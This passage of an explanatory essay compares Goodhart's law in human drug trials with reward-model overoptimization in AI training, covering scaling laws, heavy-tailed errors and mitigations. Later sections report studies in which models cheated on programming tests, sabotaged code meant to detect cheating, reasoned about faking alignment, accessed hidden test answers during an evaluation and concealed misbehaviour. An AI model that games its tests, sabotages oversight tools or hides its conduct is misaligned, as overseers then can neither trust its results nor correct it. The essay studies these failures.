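The peak is where the derivative equals zero. The derivative is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β ln d − β for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
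|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks one standard deviation above its starting point at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. The gain disappears at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. Someone using best-of-n with these values could lose some of the gain by sampling too many answers but would run out of money before losing all of it, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

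Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is known to be wrong at d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Alternatives with a finite slope there either predicted worse or needed an extra parameter.

Larger proxies overoptimized less, as did proxies trained on more comparisons, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance. It only kept the model from moving as far, as ending the training earlier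 would have done. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### Which term belongs to which Goodhart type

Gao and colleagues interpret the two curves with Garrabrant's taxonomy. They model regressional Goodhart with the same formula as the invented trial, with the gold score as the true effect, the proxy score as the measured one and normal noise between them. Because the multiplier B is positive, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so this kind of regressional Goodhart can make the improvement disappointing but cannot make quality fall.

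The gold score did fall, so something else must have contributed. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart and attribute the β term to it. As the language model moves away from its starting point, it writes answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the link between the two scores is weaker for such answers. β shrank smoothly as the reward models grew, which fits this explanation if larger models score unfamiliar answers more accurately. The other possibility they mention is that the noise has a different distribution. Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a normal curve, can also make strong optimization fail.

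They find regressional Goodhart in the α term, specifically in the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score. This part of the reading is less secure because it assumes that the proxy score rises linearly with d, and a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly. In the reinforcement learning curve, the division between α and β also depends on the unit. Measuring the KL divergence in bits instead of nats would leave the curve unchanged but move part of β's contribution into α. So only the best-of-n curve can cleanly separate the two types of Goodhart.

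Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in such data. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models could not deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### The gold judge is also a model

The experiment measures how far the small proxy model's scores depart from those of the larger gold model. It does not measure how far the gold model's scores depart from the choices of the people it learned from, or how far those choices depart from what the people really wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation. They also point out that reward models may make similar mistakes, in which case the gold model would miss some of the errors that the proxy rewards.

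One of their examples shows how odd the gold model's scores could be. The prompt was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was the correct one, a sponge, which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The winner out of a hundred was a muddled description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The winner out of 30,000 described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability". It scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, so even the gold model scored a pompous wrong answer above a short correct one. A single question proves little, and the researchers stress that individual questions don't follow the average trend.

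*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) avoids this problem by testing best-of-n on questions with known answers, using a small open model from Meta. On primary-school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent when the reward model chose among 512 answers. On hard reasoning tasks it fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent, so the answers that the reward model scored highest were almost always wrong. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore not just an artefact of using a model as the judge. Yu and colleagues give the same explanation, that a larger n brings in untypical answers which the reward model cannot score reliably.

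### Later work on the shape of the curve

Quality often falls, but this is not inevitable. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n the average true score has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their abstract calls the rise and fall an "inevitable property" of such methods, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

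Khalaf and colleagues also show that errors among a few top answers are enough to cause a decline. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true score except among the proxy's top 5 per cent, where they reversed the relationship. A random answer has a 5 per cent chance of falling in that group, but the answer the proxy ranks highest out of fifty has a 92 per cent chance.

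The decline they call a winner's curse is better described as extremal Goodhart, because the true score falls with more selection and, in their 60,000 answers, the proxy fails only at the extreme. In the invented trial, by contrast, the winner's true effect would keep rising slowly as the number of candidates grew, no matter how inflated its measured effect was.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much a developer can gain by collecting more comparisons. They repeated Gao's design with a much larger, 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the n that gave the highest gold score. That peak score grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), collecting 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons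 instead of 600, would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

This law fits the data well, but it did clearly better than plain ln M only for the two larger proxies. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak, and plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, so it is safe to conclude that more data helps, but by less and less. The theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with ln M, since the data can't support going further.

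Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why the gain is limited but not why the true score then falls. In their mathematical model, the reward model gives each answer its expected true value given the comparisons. This is the ideal shrunken estimate, and choosing answers by it cannot lower the true score. Real reward models are less well calibrated, especially on unfamiliar answers. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues looked only at the peak for each proxy, so their law does not cover the declines.

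Overoptimization also occurs without a trained reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same decline in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. Another common approach replaces the reward model with a general language model that marks answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on medical and scientific questions in *Rubric Dropout*.

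They trained a model with 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning against a cheap judge model. Every twenty steps, that judge and a stronger one, about twenty times as expensive, scored the model's answers to new questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

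Yang and colleagues argue that a judge that was merely too harsh or too lenient would shift the whole curve, but could not make one curve fall while the other rose. They accept that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers change. Their other evidence is that the model's answers became uniform and template-like late in training.

The type of Goodhart here depends on which part of the process one looks at. Yang and colleagues imagine a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary because the rubric rewards good organisation. Adding the summary without organising the content would be causal Goodhart. But useless summaries alone would only waste effort, and the falling score suggests the answers also got worse. That could be extremal Goodhart, or the shortcuts may have displaced useful content.

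### Ways to prevent the decline

The most direct remedy is to stop raising n where the true score peaks. Khalaf and colleagues estimate that point from a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores, so they need a trustworthy gold score only for a single calibration. They also soften the selection, so that a higher score makes an answer more likely to be chosen but the highest-scoring answer is not always chosen. In their test with the faulty top 5 per cent, a well-tuned soft rule gave a true score about 10 per cent higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

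Developers can also ask for new human judgements as the model changes. They collect preferences on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue, so that it always learns from the kind of answer it will have to score. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning curve implies for k such rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

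The extra term, βd ln k, reduces the damage from β and leaves α unchanged. The same calculus as before shows that the peak is k times as far out and k times as high. This prediction seems far too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of training on small models. Retraining reduced overoptimization, but the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every method. Keeping all the earlier preference data helped a lot. Continuing from the previous round's language model was riskier than restarting from the original, because flaws learned early often persisted.

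A developer who can't collect new judgements can make training rely less on the scores of unfamiliar answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an early method, which trains several reward models and combines their scores. If the models' errors differ, an answer that one model overrates may not be overrated by the others. Yu and colleagues use a method that needs less computation. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When its prediction is badly wrong, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from the score.

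With the penalty, accuracy on the maths problems peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent with 512 answers. On the hard reasoning tasks, accuracy with the reward model and penalty together still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent. The penalty alone, which selects the most ordinary answer, reached 22.1 per cent, better than any use of the reward model.

Too much caution also hurts performance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard method of preparing for the worst case reached a lower peak gold score than reinforcement learning with no special protection. A penalty on unusual answers lowers the scores of unusually good answers as well as bad ones.

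Yang and colleagues make the score itself harder to exploit by removing a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a shortcut that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. With about half the criteria removed, the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps rose from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on the medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on the scientific ones. But the change slows the decline without removing its cause, and the score on the scientific questions still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

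### Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks

Many programming tasks use automatic tests instead of a learned score. These tests seem much harder to exploit than a reward model, but they are still a proxy for a program that works. Developers also use them to train models with reinforcement learning, and a model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that also covers exploiting a reward model.

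In November 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the point where it began to cheat regularly, its behaviour also worsened on many unrelated safety tests, which they had not expected.

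When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half its responses included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. It also cooperated with fictional malicious users, and it did all of this without being trained to.

Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but the problems persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied and, most surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. A model told this still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. A plausible explanation is that, without that statement, the model learns to associate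 cheating with being a system that breaks rules in general.

The cheating itself fits Gao and colleagues' definition of adversarial Goodhart, since the model actively manipulates the proxy. Someone could object that Garrabrant's adversary has its own aims, while this model only repeated behaviour that training had reinforced. On that view the cheating is closer to extremal Goodhart, because training had pushed the model to unusual programs for which passing the tests no longer meant the program worked.

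None of the four types describes the sabotage well, because it did not raise the score on the training tasks and so did not exploit the proxy. The experiment shows what may follow once a model has learned to cheat. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating was possible.

### One model, three time horizons

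Cheating can also spoil the measurements that outsiders use to judge a model. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model runs.

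METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as raising the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model obtained information about a task's hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

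The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer the same as working it out, and gives a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts would bias the result if the model cheated more on the tasks it found hardest. It also removes all the data on several of the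 longest tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the general trend and on other test results that OpenAI provided. A confidentiality agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the published text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal independent oversight.

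Unlike the reward model experiments, this evaluation involved no training against the score, so the cheating can't be an effect of optimizing for METR's tasks. The model may have picked up the habit in its earlier training, but METR doesn't settle where it came from, and notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The case is adversarial Goodhart by Gao and colleagues' definition, and it fits that definition better than the training experiment does, because the model looked for the hidden answers during the test itself. This doesn't establish that the model had anything like an intention to deceive, although METR also reports incidents in which it concealed misbehaviour.

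METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR also welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looks innocent, that appearance would become another proxy to exploit. METR says it might become more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection.

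## Where weak selection and strong optimization part ways

Organisers of human trials and AI developers both choose using an imperfect score. In the trials, the winner was usually worse than it looked, but in the reward model experiments the true outcome sometimes fell while the score kept rising. The difference could come from how strongly people select or from the kind of error in the score, and both matter.

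### One scale for both settings

The KL divergence works for a trial as well as for a language model. By the best-of-n formula, keeping the best of forty candidates shifts the distribution of scores by

ln 40 − 39/40 = 2.7 nats

Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n experiments up to about 10 nats, so a trial of forty candidates falls in the lower part of their range. Choosing among 512 answers is 5.2 nats, and at that point the maths accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured had already fallen below its peak.

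The figure of 2.7 nats is too high for the drugs themselves because it describes the shift in measured effects, which include sampling error. If all forty drugs were identical, the distribution of the winner's score would still be 2.7 nats from that of a typical score, but the winner would be a random draw from the forty, so the shift in the drugs themselves would be zero. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which states that adding the same noise to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses inequalities of this kind to derive the best-of-n formula as an upper bound.

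In the invented trial, the distribution of winners' true proxy effects is only about 0.6 nats from that of the whole population, about the same shift as picking the best of four drugs with perfect measurements would produce. The shift in moral effects, which correlate with the proxy at 0.3, is about 0.05 nats.

| Selection | Shift in scores (nats) | Shift in what was selected (nats) |
|---|---|---|
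| 40 drugs, 30 people per group | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 40 drugs, 500 people per group | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Best of 512 answers | 5.2 | up to 5.2 |
| Best of 60,000 answers | 10.0 | up to 10.0 |

No such discount applies to the language model rows, because a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. Its error is fixed for each answer, as proxy error is for each drug, so selecting for these errors changes which answers come out.

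A larger trial therefore selects more strongly, even with the same number of candidates. With 30 people per group, the winner's true proxy effect is in the top 5 per cent of the population about 27 per cent of the time. With 500 per group, it is there about 70 per cent of the time. If the proxy failed in that top 5 per cent, as in the example Khalaf and colleagues built, the larger trial would choose worse drugs. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has shown such a failure for a real moral enhancer.

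The scale is only a rough guide across settings. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Training can change a model in ways unrelated to the score, which adds nats but no optimization, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. When they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

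The number also depends on the direction of comparison. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* also gives a bound for the divergence of the original distribution from the selected one, n − 1 − ln n. For the best of forty that is 35 nats instead of 2.7, because selection almost never picks a poor candidate and this version of the measure penalises that heavily. Neither version depends on how much the candidates differ, so the best of forty drugs is 2.7 nats from the original distribution whether the drugs are nearly identical or wildly different.

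### Normal error never turns a gain into a loss

Suppose the researchers in the invented trial could test far more candidates, still with 30 people per group. The winner of a thousand would have an average measured effect of 0.97 and a true proxy effect of 0.24. For the winner of a million, these would be 1.45 and 0.37, compared with a true effect of 0.16 for the winner of forty. Choosing from a million shifts the scores by 12.8 nats, more than Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n experiment, yet the true effect is still rising. The gap between the measured and true effects also grows, from 0.49 with forty candidates to 1.09 with a million, but it never cancels the gain because the true effect is always a quarter of the measured one.

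This calculation assumes that the error is independent of the true effect. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. If goal and error are jointly normal, the expected goal at a proxy score m is

E[goal | proxy = m] = m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

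when both averages are zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the equivalent result for everything above a high threshold. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The invented trial breaks this assumption, since its sampling error has about three times the variance of the true effects, but there c is zero and the fraction is simply B.

With normal distributions, the expected goal is a straight line, so its slope never changes sign. If a + c is negative, selection does harm from the start, as with the drugs that raise the money sent by making people reckless, where the correlation between proxy and moral effect is −0.3. If weak selection helps, strong selection helps too. A pilot that measured the real goal under mild selection would therefore show whether any amount of selection would raise or lower it, provided the distributions are normal.

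The score does become a worse guide among the highest-scoring candidates. Measured and true effects correlate at 0.50 across all candidates in the invented trial, but at only about 0.19 among the top 2.5%. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that this correlation falls towards zero as the threshold rises, and they call the case where the correlation fades but the goal still rises "benign".

### Errors with heavy tails

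A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent quantities with heavy tails have a very large sum, usually one is enormous and the other is ordinary. So if the error in a score has a heavy tail and the goal does not, an extreme score probably combines an enormous error with an ordinary value of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed a goal that lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the error. If the error is exponential, the expected goal rises at first and then stays level however hard one selects. If the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply and ends up at the average of unselected candidates. This happens even when the error is small, as in their illustration, where its standard deviation was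 1/256 of the goal's.

They draw a cautious rule from the power-law case. If the proxy correlates with the goal at 0.99, a selector should keep at least about 14 per cent of the candidates. Keeping only one in forty would require a correlation of about 0.9997. The rule applies to power-law errors and is far too strict for normally distributed ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold brings the expected true value back to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. So heavy tails alone can erase the benefit of selecting, but they can't make the expected result worse than picking at random.

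Kwa and colleagues also showed that a limit on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, for any t above 1, so that the average score is 1.5. The chance of a score above 1,000 is then one in a billion. Changing a system so that it produces such a score one time in a thousand doubles the average, but the KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, so a developer who watched only that measure would see almost no change. With a normal distribution, an increase as large relative to the standard deviation would require at least 1.5 nats.

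They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normal, while the scores of 30,000 random sequences were more ambiguous for one of the two reward models. They also searched for a text with an extreme score, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would take 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, although a stronger search might find otherwise.

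Independent errors with light tails should not produce the decline in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true values, so that the answers a reward model overrates most are also bad answers. They also mention another possible explanation, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

Sampling error in a human trial is very unlikely to have a heavy tail, because it averages over dozens of people on a bounded scale. Mistakes in running the experiment may have one, and such a mistake probably caused the 2010 envelope result. If rare mistakes like this can add almost any amount to a score, a researcher who searches the literature for the most striking effects will mostly find mistakes. The theorem would then predict an average drug at the top of the list, not a harmful one. Applying the theorem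 here is a guess, because we don't know how such mistakes are distributed.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Selection can fail without heavy tails if the error is larger for some candidates than for others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. The proxy is right on average at every true value, and nothing has a heavy tail. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from ordinary candidates with lucky errors, so the expected true value falls back to the average. A drug programme would resemble this if it tested its unremarkable candidates in small trials and the rest in large ones, then ranked them all by raw score.

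Dependence can also make selection much worse than random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. As selection becomes stronger, the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another case in which low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. There the expected goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

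El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a failure caused by a large search alone, without any learning. They drew 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The score used to pick a version underestimated this drift, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction across all the versions. The highest-scoring version had a true value of 986, less than 2 per cent of the highest true value, 56,539. Choosing the best of 100,000 amounts to 10.5 nats of selection. They do not offer the example as compelling evidence about real systems.

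### A curve that turns down

An invented curve shows how the same relationship can look harmless in a trial and do damage elsewhere. Suppose a drug's true proxy effect is x, in standard deviations, and its moral value is

moral value = x − x²/2

At x = 0.65 the value is 0.44. It peaks at 0.50 when x = 1, returns to zero at x = 2 and is −1.5 at x = 3. For small effects the squared term hardly matters. At x = 0.3 the value is 0.255, so assuming that each unit of proxy is worth one unit of moral value gives an error of only 0.045. Even if researchers could measure moral conduct directly, they would need about 7,700 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shortfall that small.

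Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this form of extremal Goodhart "model insufficiency". People learn a simple relationship in the range they have observed, and selection then moves them to where the terms they left out become important. The other form is a change of regime, in which the relationship itself is different beyond some boundary. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. A drug that raised trust up to some dose and caused confusion above it would be similar.

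One round of screening can't get far enough along the curve to do harm. On average, the winner of the invented trial has a true proxy effect of 0.16, where the curve is almost straight. A true effect of 1 would be 6.7 standard deviations above the average candidate, so in practice none of the forty has one. Even if researchers measured a million candidates without error, the best would have a proxy effect of about 0.73 and a moral value of about 0.46, where the curve is still rising. A large number of nats becomes dangerous only when some candidates are far out on the curve.

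### Whether regressional Goodhart is Goodhart's law

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart doesn't belong in the taxonomy. In the usual wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. But if a seven-foot basketball player is better on average than one of six foot three, height is as good a measure at the top as it was before. It was always imperfect, so choosing by it gives an imperfect result, which the post doesn't think deserves to be called a law. The post would reserve the term "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error that everyone should expect. It grants that the shortfall can still surprise people, because the tallest person is so rarely the best player even when height and skill are closely related.

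Manheim and Garrabrant take the opposite view, calling the regressional effect the simplest and most fundamental type. Manheim's reply to the post refers readers to their paper for a clearer account but doesn't answer the objection directly. Whether the effect meets their general definition, a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, depends on which relationship one means. In the normal case, the correlation among the top candidates collapses, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising.

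Papers also use "weak" and "strong" inconsistently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when goal and proxy become negatively correlated among the top candidates, as in their power-law example. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, so the same example is "weak" by their definition. For someone choosing a drug or training a model, it is more useful to ask whether further selection would raise the goal, leave it level or lower it.

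Regressional and extremal Goodhart may differ in kind or only in degree. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the types of Goodhart tend to appear in order as optimization becomes stronger, with regressional first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial. They compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between estimating within the range of the data and estimating beyond it. This makes the difference sound like one of degree, and for the invented curve it is, since the squared term already lowers the value by 0.21 at x = 0.65 and no point marks the start of a new failure.

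But stronger selection alone can't turn one type into the other. With normal errors, picking the best of a million candidates brings the same kind of disappointment as picking the best of forty. Reversal requires something the normal case lacks, either a nonlinear relationship, a heavy tail or an error that depends on the goal. The mechanisms therefore differ in kind, and the strength of selection determines how much each contributes.

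### The cases side by side

The table treats a retest as another use of the same measure, on new people or on the same answer.

| Case | Source of error | Strength of selection | What a retest shows | What works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty invented drugs | Sampling error and proxy error | Weak (2.7 nats in scores, 0.6 in drugs) | A much smaller effect | Larger groups and shrinkage, then a better proxy |
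| Oxytocin and the envelope | Probably an experimenter who knew the groups | One striking result | No effect | Keeping experimenters unaware of the groups |
| Implicit-bias contest | A score that moves without lasting change | Weak, with some revision between rounds | The same effect at once, almost none days later | Later and different measures |
| Penn-Geisinger flu texts | Sampling error | Weak (best of 19, 2.0 nats) | Probably little lead over the average text | Shrinkage |
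| Best of a few answers | Errors of the reward model on ordinary answers | Weak (best of ten, 1.4 nats) | The same score | A better reward model or a second judge |
| Best of hundreds of answers, or long training | Errors on unusual answers | Strong | The same high score, though the answer may be worse | Stopping early, or new human judgements |
| Cheating on programming tests | A loophole in the tests | Strong | The program passes again | Closing the loophole, or different tests |

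A reward model that gives a bad answer a high score will give it the same score every time, so the remedies that work in AI training either change the reward model or limit how far the trained model moves from its starting point.

Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, a way to limit selection without knowing where the proxy fails. One picks at random from the top fraction f of a group one trusts on average, instead of taking the best candidate. If the average error in that group is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case all the error is among the options kept. Choosing at random from the top four of forty drugs would limit the expected overestimate to ten times the average error, however the errors are distributed. If the errors were normal, this would reduce the expected gain by about a fifth. They point out that someone has to supply the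 trusted group and a value for c, and that a smaller f will seem to improve results until it suddenly stops doing so.

### Mild AI selection and extreme human selection

AI developers can select weakly too, so the contrast between the two settings is not a fixed difference between humans and machines. A developer who shows users the best of ten answers selects about as hard as a small drug programme, at 1.4 nats. On the invented best-of-n curve from the last section, which peaks at 4 nats, that answer has a gold score of 0.83, compared with 1.0 at the peak. The developer would be somewhat disappointed, like the organiser of a trial, but would still do better than by showing a random answer. The main difference is that scoring the answer again with the reward model reveals nothing, so the developer needs another judge to measure the disappointment.

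Human screening could become strong optimization in several ways. Those described below are inferences from the invented curve, not research findings.

The first route is repeated rounds of selection. Suppose the researchers test forty drugs with 30 people per group, design forty variants of the winner, and repeat the process. Suppose also that the variants' true proxy effects spread around the winner's as widely as the original forty spread around zero. Each round then adds about 0.16 to the average proxy effect. After six rounds it is about 1, where moral value peaks, and after twelve moral value is back where it started. Twelve rounds would use about 29,000 volunteers, fewer than the single programme with 500 per group.

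After six rounds the winner would be more than 20 nats from the original population. Reaching that distance in one round would take about ten billion drugs, measured without error. The distance grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, as it did with the number of steps in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments. Selecting in stages is also efficient in text generation. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing block by block, instead of among whole answers, gives a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with about a tenth as many samples.

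The teams in the implicit-bias contest already did something like this when they rewrote their exercises between rounds to lower the score. They made small changes over four rounds, so they probably didn't optimize very far, but the contest had no measure that would have shown moral harm.

Raising a drug's dose could reduce its moral value even with hardly any selection. If the drug's proxy effect is 0.3 at one dose and grows in proportion to the dose, ten times the dose gives an effect of 3, and the moral value in this invented example drops from 0.26 to −1.5. Picking the best of five doses produces a KL divergence of only 0.8 nats, which is too small to signal the problem.

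Laboratory measures offer some protection because many have a ceiling. Distrustful men on placebo sent about 7 of their 12 points in the trust game, so no drug could raise their average by much more than one standard deviation. This fits Kwa and colleagues' advice that a bounded score prevents the heavy-tailed failure. But a ceiling on the score doesn't stop the drug's other effects from growing with the dose.

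The third route is to replace volunteers with simulated ones, such as language models that answer as people would. Researchers could then screen thousands of messages or exercises for almost nothing. Picking the best of a thousand is 5.9 nats of selection and the best of ten thousand is 8.2, which is within the range where Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Researchers could also run each simulation many times, which would remove the sampling error that weakens selection in real trials. The simulator's own errors would remain, and the winning message might be one that appeals to the simulator more than to people. Testing the top few on real volunteers would catch many such failures, provided the final choice was based on the volunteers' results.

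### Many small trials or a few large ones

Larger groups reduce noise and help a programme find better drugs, but if the number of volunteers is fixed, it must test fewer candidates. The economist Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues studied this trade-off in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), using experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine. They argued that if a few ideas are far better than the rest, a company should test many ideas on small samples, because even a small test can pick out an exceptional one. If the best ideas are only slightly better than the others, it should test fewer ideas on larger samples.

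The invented programme illustrates the difference. The table shows five ways of dividing its 2,400 volunteers, with a separate placebo group for each drug, under two assumptions about the true proxy effects. In the first, the effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, as before. In the second, one drug in a hundred has an effect of 1.0 and the rest do nothing, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.10.

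| Drugs tested | People per group | Winner's true effect, normal case | Winner's true effect, rare successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 80 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

In the normal case an intermediate design does best, and the forty small trials are only slightly worse. With rare successes, eighty tiny trials yield nearly three times as much as fifteen larger ones, because most sets of fifteen drugs contain no success. Small trials can therefore be the right design for a search, even though each gives a bad estimate.

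The eighty trials can't be the last step, because in the case where working drugs are rare, their winner has only a 38 per cent chance of working. A retest with 30 people per group would be enough to settle whether it works, since it would detect an effect of 1.0 about 97 per cent of the time.

The case for many small trials weakens if the successful drugs have smaller effects. If one drug in a hundred had an effect of 0.5 instead of 1.0, the best number to test would be about thirty or forty, and the winner's average effect would be only 0.08. The research on moral enhancers gives little reason to expect effects larger than 0.5. The best exercise in the bias contest had a pooled effect of about 0.5, on a test that several exercises seem to have coached people to pass.

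El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied cases where the goal and the proxy's error both follow power laws. When the goal has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes an almost perfect guide among the very best candidates, but its correlation with the goal among them turns negative if the error has a much thicker tail. In one example of this reversal, where the error was small, the correlation turned negative only when selection reached about one candidate in four million.

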